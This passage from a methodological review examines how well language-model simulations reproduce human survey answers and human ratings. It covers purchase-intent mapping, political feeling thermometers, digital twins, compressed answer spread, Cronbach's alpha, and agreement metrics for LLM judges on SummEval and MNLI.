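SSR produced a better histogram than direct numbers in every comparison, but its advantage in ranking was less consistent. When GPT-4o received only the text of the product description, direct numbers reached 90% attainment and SSR reached 83%. Gemini's follow-up ratings also ranked products about as well as SSR did.

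The simulated averages also vary more between products than the human averages. Maier and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because simulated consumers seem less prone to rate everything favourably and could separate good ideas from bad ones more clearly. But a company that applied a fixed pass mark would make different decisions with simulated ratings than with human ones. If both sets of averages follow a bell curve and the human averages have an SD of 0.2, about 84% of the products would pass a mark of 3.8 with human ratings, and about 46% with GPT-4o's SSR ratings.

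### A good histogram without a ranking

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern from the direct numbers. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic details from Gemini's instructions, KS similarity rose to 0.91, the best figure for the product images, and the mean and SD of the product averages nearly matched the human ones. But the ranking was poor, with the main text reporting an attainment of 50%, against 92% with demographic details. Each figure comes from whichever anchor set did best. Averaged over all six sets, attainment was 16% without the details and 91% with them.

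They suggest that a model without a detailed persona rates products favourably in general and makes too little use of the information about each one. Its histograms would still match the human ones well, because those also hardly differed between products. KS similarity compares one product at a time, so a method can score highly by giving nearly the same favourable histogram to all 57 products.

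Gemini's replies still contained some of the lost ranking information. Follow-up ratings of replies written without demographic details reached 64% attainment, so the replies distinguished between products better than the SSR scores did.

The simplest baseline for KS similarity would be the pooled human histogram from other surveys, which ignores the product. Maier and colleagues compared SSR with a more elaborate baseline, the decision-tree program LightGBM. They trained it on half the surveys, using participants' demographics and coarse product features such as price tier, and tested it on the other half. It had a KS similarity of 0.80 and an attainment of 65%, compared with 0.88 and 88% for GPT-4o with SSR.

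### How much of the spread the mapping adds

Maier and colleagues conclude that narrow and skewed histograms result from how researchers elicit the answers, not from an intrinsic limit of language models. The jump in KS similarity from 0.26 to 0.88 with the same model supports this, as does work on other tasks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B named only two destinations over 300 separate requests to choose one for flights from the same airport, but listed 35 when asked once for a whole distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two approaches with human data on nine tasks and found that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than those built from repeated answers. The main exception was models trained specifically on behavioural data.

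As with the moral ratings, models can express more variety than their single answers contain. But part of SSR's spread comes from the way it is calculated. The variance of an SSR histogram is the average variance within each reply's set of probabilities plus the variance between the replies' average ratings. Only the second part reflects differences between simulated consumers. In the invented example, a single reply produces an SD of 0.92, so the panel would still seem to hold a realistic range of opinions if every consumer wrote that same sentence.

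The experiment without demographic details comes close to this case. Every simulated consumer received the same instructions for a given product, so their replies could differ only through the model's random choice of words. Their histograms still fit the human ones better than the histograms of consumers with demographic details did. Follow-up ratings of the same replies had a KS similarity of only 0.67, so the mapping accounts for 0.24 of the 0.91 similarity.

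With demographic details, GPT-4o's KS similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when a written reply and a follow-up rating replaced the direct number, and to 0.88 when SSR replaced the follow-up rating. About three quarters of the improvement came from the first step. For Gemini, the two steps added 0.20 and 0.21. The written reply alone doesn't explain the first step's gain, because Maier and colleagues found that follow-up ratings avoided narrow histograms only when the instructions included examples of which sentiments deserve which rating.

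SSR also has an optional setting that changes the width of the histogram by sharpening or flattening the probabilities. Maier and colleagues left it at its neutral value. Halving it in the invented example would raise the probability of a 4 from 41% to 55% and lower the SD from 0.92 to 0.73. Maier and colleagues also optimised the anchor statements by hand for these 57 surveys, and caution that it is unclear how well the anchors would work elsewhere. The KS similarity of 0.88 is therefore partly the result of fitting, even though nobody trained a model on the human answers.

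Differences between simulated consumers are not necessarily realistic either. The models reproduced the human patterns for age and income fairly well, but were less consistent for gender, region and ethnicity. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models' answers to attitude surveys are tied far more tightly to demographic traits than people's are, so a spread of opinion among simulated respondents can come from exaggerated demographic differences.

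*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that an aggregate match can hide. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or its members may answer differently from real people like them. If the panel has too many young urban shoppers, a company can give them less weight. If the model overstates how much those shoppers want the product, reweighting won't fix the error, and the company needs human answers to the question to correct it.

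### Self-rating and semantic mapping on 345 texts

A matching histogram does not show that each answer received the right rating. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested the ratings of individual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers in five personal styles, with each answer meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. The same model then rated the answers, as did GPT-4o and a version of SSR with different anchors and a different embedding model. The error is the assigned rating minus the intended rating.

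| Rater | Exactly right | Within one point | Mean error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rating its own texts | 73% | 100% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, rating Claude's texts | 75% | 100% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| SSR | 50% | 90% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

The errors of the semantic mapping varied about four times as much as those of self-rating. On this evidence, the self-ratings are more accurate. Vera Pichardo calls the smaller variance "compression" and warns that ratings from language models look more precise than they are. But these are variances of errors, not of ratings. A rater that always gave the intended rating would have zero error variance, yet its ratings would be spread exactly as intended.

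Their weakness is that they are about a quarter of a point low on average. Averaging over more texts doesn't remove this gap, whereas SSR's larger errors nearly cancel in the average. GPT-4o's ratings of Claude's texts were also low, so most of the gap does not come from Claude rating its own texts. Some of the gap may not be rating error, since a lower rating would be correct if Claude wrote a milder text than the instructions asked for.

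On the 40 texts about purchase intent, SSR was exactly right on 70%, against 57% for self-rating. Its accuracy depended heavily on the anchors and the embedding model. In a pilot with 17 human-written texts, replacing formal anchors ("I am very dissatisfied") with vivid ones ("I was frustrated and angry the entire time") raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. On 69 human-written texts, SSR matched the reference rating 67% of the time with one embedding model and 77% with another, against 87% for Claude's direct ratings. A single researcher set these reference ratings, and the study has no human survey answers for comparison, so it provides little evidence on whether SSR reproduces a real panel's histogram.

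### Tests with other consumers

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, used SSR in an independent study of 94 Indian women who rated three sunscreen ideas. Three products are too few to test a ranking, so the study is an application of SSR rather than a replication. They note that simulated respondents with a single prompt tend towards moderate answers, even though companies often care most about strong rejection and strong enthusiasm. They had the model answer each question as a sceptic, a balanced respondent and an enthusiast, then averaged the SSR probabilities. Using these three roles widens the histogram by design, so a better match would not show that the model had predicted which real consumers were sceptical. They also found that the models' reasons often sounded plausible but repeated the product description instead of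 matching the respondents' own reasons.

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without SSR on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In it, 52 people in their twenties said which instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under 12 promotions. They also included a simple baseline, the pooled human histogram, which predicts the same distribution of answers for every promotion and so has a correlation of zero.

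For the number of packs, the pooled histogram was closer to the human answers than any model was, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini nevertheless had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages across promotions. Having the models write out reasons before answering did not help. Across all the questions, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers rose from 0.264 to 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning.

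Moon and colleagues point out that the promotions changed people's answers only modestly, which makes the pooled histogram hard to beat. Brand choice depended more on the promotion. For that question, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did well on both measures. Its correlation with the human choices was 0.96, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled histogram.

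## Survey answers: right averages, too little spread

In the purchase-intent surveys, people gave most products similar ratings. Opinion surveys ask about topics people disagree on, such as politics, religion or whether strangers can be trusted. Researchers mostly run them to learn how opinions are split and who holds which view, which they can't learn from an average.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, got promising results from simulated survey respondents. They took participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of US voters, and turned each person's age, race, party, ideology and other traits into a short first-person description. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. Argyle and colleagues called the result a silicon sample. Donald Trump's share of the two-party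 vote in 2016 was 43.2% in the silicon sample and 47.7% among the real participants. The gap between simulated and real vote shares was 1.3 points in 2012 and 6 points in 2020. The simulated vote matched the real person's vote in 85% to 89% of cases.

But vote choice is an easy test because it has only two options, like a yes/no label. The descriptions also included party and ideology, which nearly determine the vote for many people. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party, not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues said that the method does not simulate specific individuals and proposed it mainly for exploring hypotheses before paying for human participants.

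### Feeling thermometers

A team of political scientists then used a feeling thermometer, which asks how warmly someone feels towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and so leaves far more room for error. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the traits of 7,530 real participants in the 2016 and 2020 ANES, including age, race, income, party and ideology, and collected 30 sets of ratings for each participant. They compared these with the participants' own ratings of 11 groups.

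Every ChatGPT average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and ChatGPT ranked the groups from coldest to warmest in largely the same order. Being within one standard deviation is a loose test, since the sampling error of an average over 7,530 people is about a hundredth of that. ChatGPT's ratings also varied less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups.

Errors were larger within the parties. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors were 10 to 20 points, or 0.5 to 1 SD. The two parties' errors partly cancelled in the overall averages.

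A narrow spread also misleads researchers who use simulated answers to plan a survey. The team calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. They measured hostility as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. In the ANES the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with an SD of 31.4. In ChatGPT's answers it had grown by 12.5 points, with an SD of 16.1. The required sample is proportional to the square of the ratio of SD to growth. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, ChatGPT's figures imply a sample of 33 people, while the ANES figures imply about 300. The narrower spread accounts for a factor of 3.8 in this roughly tenfold difference, and the exaggerated growth for the remaining factor of 2.6.

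Political scientists usually want to know how opinions vary with traits, for instance whether older people feel warmer towards a group than younger people of the same party and income. The team ran the same regressions on the human and ChatGPT ratings. In 48% of cases the ChatGPT coefficient differed significantly from the human one, and in 32% of those it had the opposite sign. About 15% of all the coefficients would therefore have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion about the direction of the effect. The ideology coefficients matched best. The party coefficients mostly had the right sign but tended to be too large.

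The answers also depended on the prompt and the date. Leaving party and ideology out of the description greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups, while leaving out age, race and income made almost no difference. When the team reran one prompt in June 2023, the scores were close to those from April. By July OpenAI had updated the model, and the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. The researchers could not find out what had changed. They considered their setting favourable because the ANES is well known and older than the model's training data. Simulations of other surveys and countries did worse.

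### Newer models and fuller descriptions

The problem persists in models much newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement at work and their own performance. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees and answered the same questions for every one. The profiles listed 11 facts, such as age, education and role.

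The SD of a person's answers across the questions was 1.19 points for real people and 0.79 for simulated ones. On average, the models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often. Neither instructing the models to avoid these patterns nor showing them examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

To compare models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five measures into a similarity score from 0 to 1, covering the histograms, the correlations between questions, reliability, indirect effects and group differences. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.61, close to the bottom. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies each question's histogram and how the answers vary together, to the 163 employees who were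 not being simulated. It scored 0.82 without using a language model, which shows how little the models added. However, the copula needs real answers to the same questionnaire, which a researcher who turns to a language model may not have.

The study also tested the simulated data on the practical task of predicting how people rate their own performance from their attitudes and engagement. A regression fitted to real answers explained 28% of the variance among other real people. Regressions fitted to simulated answers had a mean R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Four of the 37 models matched the human figure, but the similarity score was a poor predictor of which ones, and MiniMax-M3 was not among them. The human sample is small, three-quarters female and from the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown, so the exact figures may not carry over to other surveys.

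Eleven facts may also be too few to describe a person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, simulated respondents each based on one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and had GPT-4.1 answer as each person's twin. In the table, accuracy is one minus the average gap between twin and person, as a share of the scale's length. The correlation is across people, so it measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who also do.

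| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Compared with using 14 traits, using the 500 answers ordered people better but barely changed accuracy. The twins' answers had a smaller SD than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' averages differed from the human averages by 0.35 SD on average, which Peng and colleagues equate with the error from averaging the answers of about ten people.

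A correlation of 0.2 is low, but people's answers are hard to predict from any data. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a decision-tree program, on the same background data plus up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, with no such training, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. An earlier study of twins based on two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but computed them across questions for each person. High correlations are easier to get that way, because some questions draw high answers from nearly everyone.

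Digital twins can produce plausible results for a group without tracking the individuals in it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examined 12 experimental comparisons with twins from the same panel. Many of the average effects looked plausible, but the median correlation between twins and the people they represent was 0.028 after adjustment for other influences. Such twins can do little to make an estimate more precise, even when researchers correct it with some human answers.

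### Why the spread goes missing

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer an explanation. They described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, by 31 attributes: country, nine facts about their life and 21 personal values, such as how much caring for nature matters to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person. Suchecki and Florès then measured how well the 31 attributes predicted the human and the simulated answers. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, in units where the variance of the human answers is 1.

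| Variance of the answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remainder | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

People who share a profile still give very different answers because of their personal history, their mood that day and mistakes in answering. The profile explains only 19% of the variance in human answers but most of the variance in the models' answers. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. It fits the thermometer results, in which simulated partisans differed too much between parties and too little within them.

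The models relied especially on attributes close in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% of that in human answers. Country was the best single predictor of people's answers to that question, but the models gave it much less weight overall. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again didn't restore the missing variety either. The variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the human variation that the attributes didn't predict.

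The simulated answers correlated with those of the person behind the profile at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Based on the table, the expected correlation between the answers of two real people with the same profile is about 0.19, the share of variance that the profile explains. The average answer of everyone with a given profile would correlate with individual answers at the square root of that share, 0.44. The models therefore predicted individuals slightly better than a second person with the same profile would have, but much worse than the group average would have.

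Both models exaggerated the differences between profiles and left out most of the differences between people who share a profile. If a rater always gave each profile's average answer, the variance of those answers would be 0.19. Both models' answers varied far more than that, so the models were not simply staying close to the average for each profile.

Gemini's answers had more total variance than the human answers on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. On whether children should learn obedience, the differences between profiles alone gave the models' answers more variance than all the human answers had. The models' averages were not reliably right either, missing the human averages by 0.44 SD for Gemini and 0.50 SD for GPT-5-mini. On interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" 89% of the time, compared with 33% for people. One in five people said they were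 not at all interested, compared with one in a thousand simulated respondents.

The prompts may have enlarged the effect. They always listed the personal values last, just before the question, which could have given those values extra weight. They also told the models to role-play as a consumer, which is an odd frame for questions about trust and religion. With two models run at different temperature settings, it is hard to say how much either choice mattered.

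### How Cronbach's alpha hides the loss

Researchers who develop a questionnaire usually check whether its questions measure the same thing, and the standard statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions it is:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If answers to the questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the variances of the individual questions, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the total varies much more than that sum, and alpha approaches 1.

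For a given number of questions, Cronbach's alpha depends only on the ratio of the summed question variances to the variance of the total score, so it doesn't measure how much of the scale people use. Suppose that half of a sample answers 1 to all seven questions of a test and the other half answers 4. Each question has a variance of 2.25, which sums to 15.75, and the total score has a variance of 110.25. The ratio is one seventh and alpha is exactly 1. If the first half had answered 3 instead of 1, the summed variance would be 1.75 and the variance of the total score 12.25. The ratio and alpha would be the same, although nobody would be using the lower half of the scale.

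Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found nearly this pattern in real data. In a Korean government survey, 6,245 adults rated whether they could do seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device without help, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex.

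| | Computer: people | Computer: model | Mobile: people | Mobile: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest answer to all seven questions | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

For the computer questions, the variances of the model's answers summed to 0.45 times the human sum, and the variance of its total score was 0.41 times the human variance. The human alpha of 0.965 implies that the summed variances were about 0.173 times the variance of the total score. Multiplying this ratio by 0.45/0.41 gives 0.190 for the model, and the formula for alpha then gives about 0.945, which matches the reported value apart from rounding. For the mobile questions, both the summed variances and the variance of the total score were 0.51 times the human values, so their ratio stayed the same and alpha hardly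 changed.

With real people, a narrower range of skill would have lowered alpha, because random error would have made up more of the variance. When Song and Hong simulated respondents with the model's average and spread of skill but a human amount of randomness, alpha fell by about 0.055. The model's answers were also less random than people's, which kept its alpha from falling.

The audit of 37 models found alpha above the human value in 79% of its comparisons. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this to the smaller variance of the simulated answers, but that can't be the whole reason. Moving every answer proportionally towards the average shrinks both variances in alpha's formula by the same factor and leaves alpha unchanged, so the simulated answers must also have correlated more strongly with each other than people's did.

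A developer who saw only the model's data would have merged the two lowest categories, because the lowest appeared to be hardly used, and would have added only harder questions. For the computer questions, however, the human data support keeping all four categories and adding easier questions too. Merging the two lowest categories would have nearly doubled the share of real people at the very bottom of the computer scale.

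Song and Hong then tried three preregistered changes. Dropping an instruction against stereotypes and reversing the order of the answers had almost no effect. Adding facts about each persona's device access and internet use raised the lowest category to about 1.3% of answers, still less than a tenth of the human share.

Some of these personas were described as not having used the internet in the past month. Among the 374 real people who reported the same, 78% of the answers about computer tasks were in the lowest category. Among the matching personas, 17% were in the lowest category and 75% were in the one just above. There were only 25 such personas, with 175 answers in total, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. The study used one model and one questionnaire, so it is unknown how far the gap extends to other models.

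### Four levels of match

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, propose that researchers say which kind of match they have tested and claim no more than it supports. Several of the team work at Artificial Societies, a London company that takes part in research on simulated survey populations. The paper distinguishes four levels of match.

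| Level | Test | What a pass allows a researcher to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Do averages and shares match? | The sample approximates this figure, for this question, population, model and prompt |
| Dispersion | Is the spread as wide as people's? | How widely opinion is spread and how large the minority positions are |
| Response process | Do answers shift with wording, order and repetition as people's do? | How a change of wording or context would affect answers |
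| Structure | Do answers relate to one another as people's do? | Which traits and opinions go together, and how strongly |

From the dispersion level on, the tests are two-sided, so a simulated sample can fail by being too varied or too uniform, and also by being more consistent or more neatly structured than a human sample. Kutzner and colleagues ask that every test be run within subgroups as well as overall, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

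Kutzner and colleagues ask for the first three levels in exploratory work, such as trying out question wordings. Replacing a human sample with a simulated one also requires a match in structure, evidence that experiments affect simulated people as they affect real ones, and some human answers to correct the simulated ones. Forecasting what people will do requires a comparison with their actual behaviour, since people often don't do what they say they will in a survey. Kutzner and colleagues know of no such comparison outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

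A model can pass one level and fail an earlier one. The gap in Cronbach's alpha is one of the measures of structure, and on that measure gpt-oss-120b would do well on the skills questionnaire despite failing on location and dispersion. The requirement to test subgroups also matters. Gemini's total variance of 0.87 in the European survey might pass a test of dispersion over the whole sample, but among people with the same profile its answers had less than a third of the human variance.

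## Summary quality ratings: agreement that depends on which items are counted

Several people can rate the same text, so researchers can check a model separately on the items that people agree about and the items they dispute. Survey answers about personal opinions are different, because nobody but the respondent can say whether an answer is right.

Much of the evidence comes from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that researchers often use to test LLM judges. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected summaries of each from 16 summarisation programs. Three experts who had written about summarisation rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

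- Coherence is how well the sentences form an organised whole.
- Consistency is whether the article supports everything in the summary.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.
- Relevance is whether the summary picks out the important content.

The experts rated in two rounds. In the second, they could see one another's first scores and looked again at summaries where those scores were more than two points apart. Krippendorff's alpha between them rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that the second round could pull scores towards the first-round average, so part of the experts' agreement comes from conferring, which a model cannot do.

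### A respectable alpha without the top score

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, had Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet rate each summary 20 times. They also reused ratings that GPT-4 had produced with the G-Eval scoring method. They compared each model's median rating with the three experts' median. For ratings, they used a version of alpha that penalises large gaps more than small ones.

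| Coherence | Alpha with the expert median | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The experts' alpha with one another was 0.55, so Mistral seems to come close to the human level. However, it never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, while over 24% of the summaries had an expert median of 5. It also tended to give 3 when the experts' median was between 2 and 4. G-Eval ordered the summaries almost as well as Mistral, but its alpha was far lower.

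The comparison of 0.49 with 0.55 also favors the model, because 0.49 measures its agreement with the median of three experts, while 0.55 measures agreement between individual experts. The median is steadier than one expert's rating. When Elangovan and colleagues compared Mistral with a single expert's ratings, alpha fell to about 0.42.

### Unanimous and disputed items

The main proposal is to stratify the items, grouping them by how much people agreed and calculating agreement separately for each group. The clearest results come from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table compares the human labels with Claude 3 Sonnet's majority answer.

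| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha, model and human majority | Model matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with one another. This difference comes entirely from the pairs on which people disagreed.

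Even a labeller that answers at random looks good on disputed items. Suppose two people give yes/no labels and disagree about an item. Their agreement on it is zero, but a random label always matches one of them. If they disagree on every item, with yes and no equally common, their alpha is −1 and the random labeller's alpha with either of them is about 0. If they agree on every item, their alpha is 1 and the random labeller's is still about 0. In an equal mix of the two kinds of item, the people's alpha is also 0, so the random labeller appears to do as well as they do. In a simulation with two artificial annotators, Elangovan and colleagues found that a random labeller looked as good as people, or better, when disputed items were common, but looked worse as the share of agreed items grew.

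Alpha is 1.00 by construction on items chosen because everyone agreed. A sixth person would also disagree with the five sometimes, so the gap between 0.83 and 1.00 does not show that the model is worse than a person.

The shares in the table allow a fairer comparison. If we set aside one of the five people at random, the other four agree on all the unanimous pairs (58%) and on a fifth of the pairs with a lone dissenter (a fifth of 25%, or 5%). The person set aside disagrees with the other four only in the second group, which is 5 of 63 cases, or about 8%. On the same mix of pairs, the model's answer differs from the shared label in about 12%. The model therefore does worse than another person would, by about four percentage points.

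The unanimous items still show where a model makes errors that ambiguity can't explain. These errors also tend to repeat. Claude's 20 answers to the same pair had an alpha of 0.96 with one another, so asking it again would seldom correct an error. In a similar dataset, SNLI, five people agreed that "Three women are traveling by foot" follows from a sentence about three women in dress suits who walk by a building. The small model Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly answered that it does not follow. With only five labels per pair, unanimous agreement can be due to chance. Datasets with 100 labels per pair reduce this problem.

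Mistral's coherence ratings agreed least with the experts' on summaries where the experts agreed with one another, the opposite of the pattern on MNLI. Its alpha was 0.35 on the 12% of summaries that all three experts rated the same and 0.55 on the 21% that received three different ratings.

This is probably because Mistral hardly ever gave 1s or 5s. The experts tended to agree more about very good and very bad summaries than about middling ones, so the unanimous group probably contains many of these scores. Mistral's ranking was no worse on the unanimous summaries, where its Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.62, compared with 0.57 on the most disputed ones.

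### Binned Jensen-Shannon divergence

Stratifying still reduces each item to one human rating. For tasks where people may reasonably differ, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that keeps all the ratings. It sorts items into bins by their median human rating, pools the human ratings in each bin into one histogram and the model's into another, and measures the distance between the two. The total is the average over the bins, weighted by their number of items:

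binned JSD = sum over bins of (bin's share of items) × JS(H, M)

JS(H, M) = ½ × sum of H(c) × log₂(H(c)/Q(c)) + ½ × sum of M(c) × log₂(M(c)/Q(c))

H(c) and M(c) are the shares of human and model ratings in the bin that equal c, Q(c) is their average, and the sums run over all ratings c. The result is 0 if the histograms match in every bin and 1 if they never overlap.

Elangovan and colleagues illustrate it with three invented items and two models:

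| Item | Human ratings | Median | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Items 1 and 2 share a bin. A sixth of the human ratings there are 1, two thirds are 2 and a sixth are 3. Half of each model's ratings are 1 and half are 3, so Q is one third for each of the three values. The human sum is 0.333 and the model sum is 0.585, which average to 0.459. Item 3 is alone in its bin. Model D's rating of 2 gives 0.459, and Model E's rating of 4, which no person gave, gives the maximum of 1. Averaged over the three items, the result is 0.459 for Model D and 0.639 for Model E.

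Model D therefore scores better, and Elangovan and colleagues consider this correct because Model D always gives a rating that some person gave. Alpha is −0.06 for both models, and Spearman's correlation is higher for Model E (0.87) than for Model D (0.00).

The measure's main weakness, which the same example shows, is that it ignores which item within a bin got which rating. Model E gave a 1 to the item rated 2, 2, 3 and a 3 to the item rated 1, 2, 2, while Model D did the opposite. The two models still score the same on these items, and the whole difference between them comes from item 3. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that if people all rated an item 1 and the model rated it 4, the totals could hide the error, and they recommend reporting the measure alongside stratified agreement. The measure also ignores the fact that the ratings are ordered, as Jensen-Shannon divergence always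 does.

Their code uses natural logarithms and takes the square root of each bin's divergence, which matters when comparing published values. It therefore gives 0.56 and 0.65 for the two models, out of a maximum of 0.83. On this scale, Mistral's coherence ratings score 0.36 over all summaries and 0.69 on the unanimous ones.

All the human ratings in a bin of unanimous summaries are the same, so the distance depends only on how often the model gives that rating too. The second figure, 0.69, means that Mistral gave the same rating as the humans in only about 15% to 20% of its answers, although it put these summaries in roughly the right order.

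### Four examples in the prompt

A cheap remedy is to show the model some items that people have already rated, known as few-shot prompting. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this on SummEval with four models from 2024. Each prompt contained four randomly chosen summaries with the experts' majority rating. The effect on fluency was large:

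| Fluency rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 18% | 54% | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, four examples | 0% | 1% | 7% | 24% | 68% |

Without examples, Gemini gave normal, readable summaries a 3, while the experts gave a 5 to any summary without noticeable faults. The criterion doesn't specify which use of the scale is right, so the model had little basis for following the experts' convention.

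The next table gives the total variation distance between the experts' histogram and each model's, calculated from the shares that Calderon and colleagues report. The first number in each cell is the distance without examples, and the second is the distance with four.

| Model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.54 → 0.15 | 0.87 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.31 |
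| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.73 → 0.18 | 0.88 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.25 | 0.85 → 0.31 | 0.59 → 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.14 | 0.87 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.16 |

The examples helped most on consistency and fluency, where nearly nine in ten expert ratings are 5s. If 88% of summaries get a 5, four random examples will all be 5s about 60% of the time, so the examples mainly show the model how common the top rating is. On coherence, where the experts used the whole scale, the examples made both OpenAI models' histograms slightly worse. With the examples, GPT-4o gave a 5 to 19% of the summaries, up from none, but it gave a 4 to 52%, compared with 20% for the experts.

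The examples also raised the correlation with the experts, for instance from 0.47 to 0.60 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But that correlation pools all four criteria, so a model could raise it just by learning that fluency usually earns a 5 and coherence about a 3, without judging any single summary better. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering was less effective than giving them examples on SummEval, and across five datasets it lowered performance in 45% of cases.

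### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues ran these experiments to try out a procedure for deciding when a model may replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and treat the others' ratings as the reference.
2. For each item, measure how far the model's rating and the absent annotator's rating lie from the reference. For numerical ratings the measure is the root mean squared difference, and for categories it is the share of reference labels that match.
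3. Take the share of items where the person was closer and subtract the share where the model was closer. Ties cancel out.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the result is reliably below a margin, which gives the model credit for being cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

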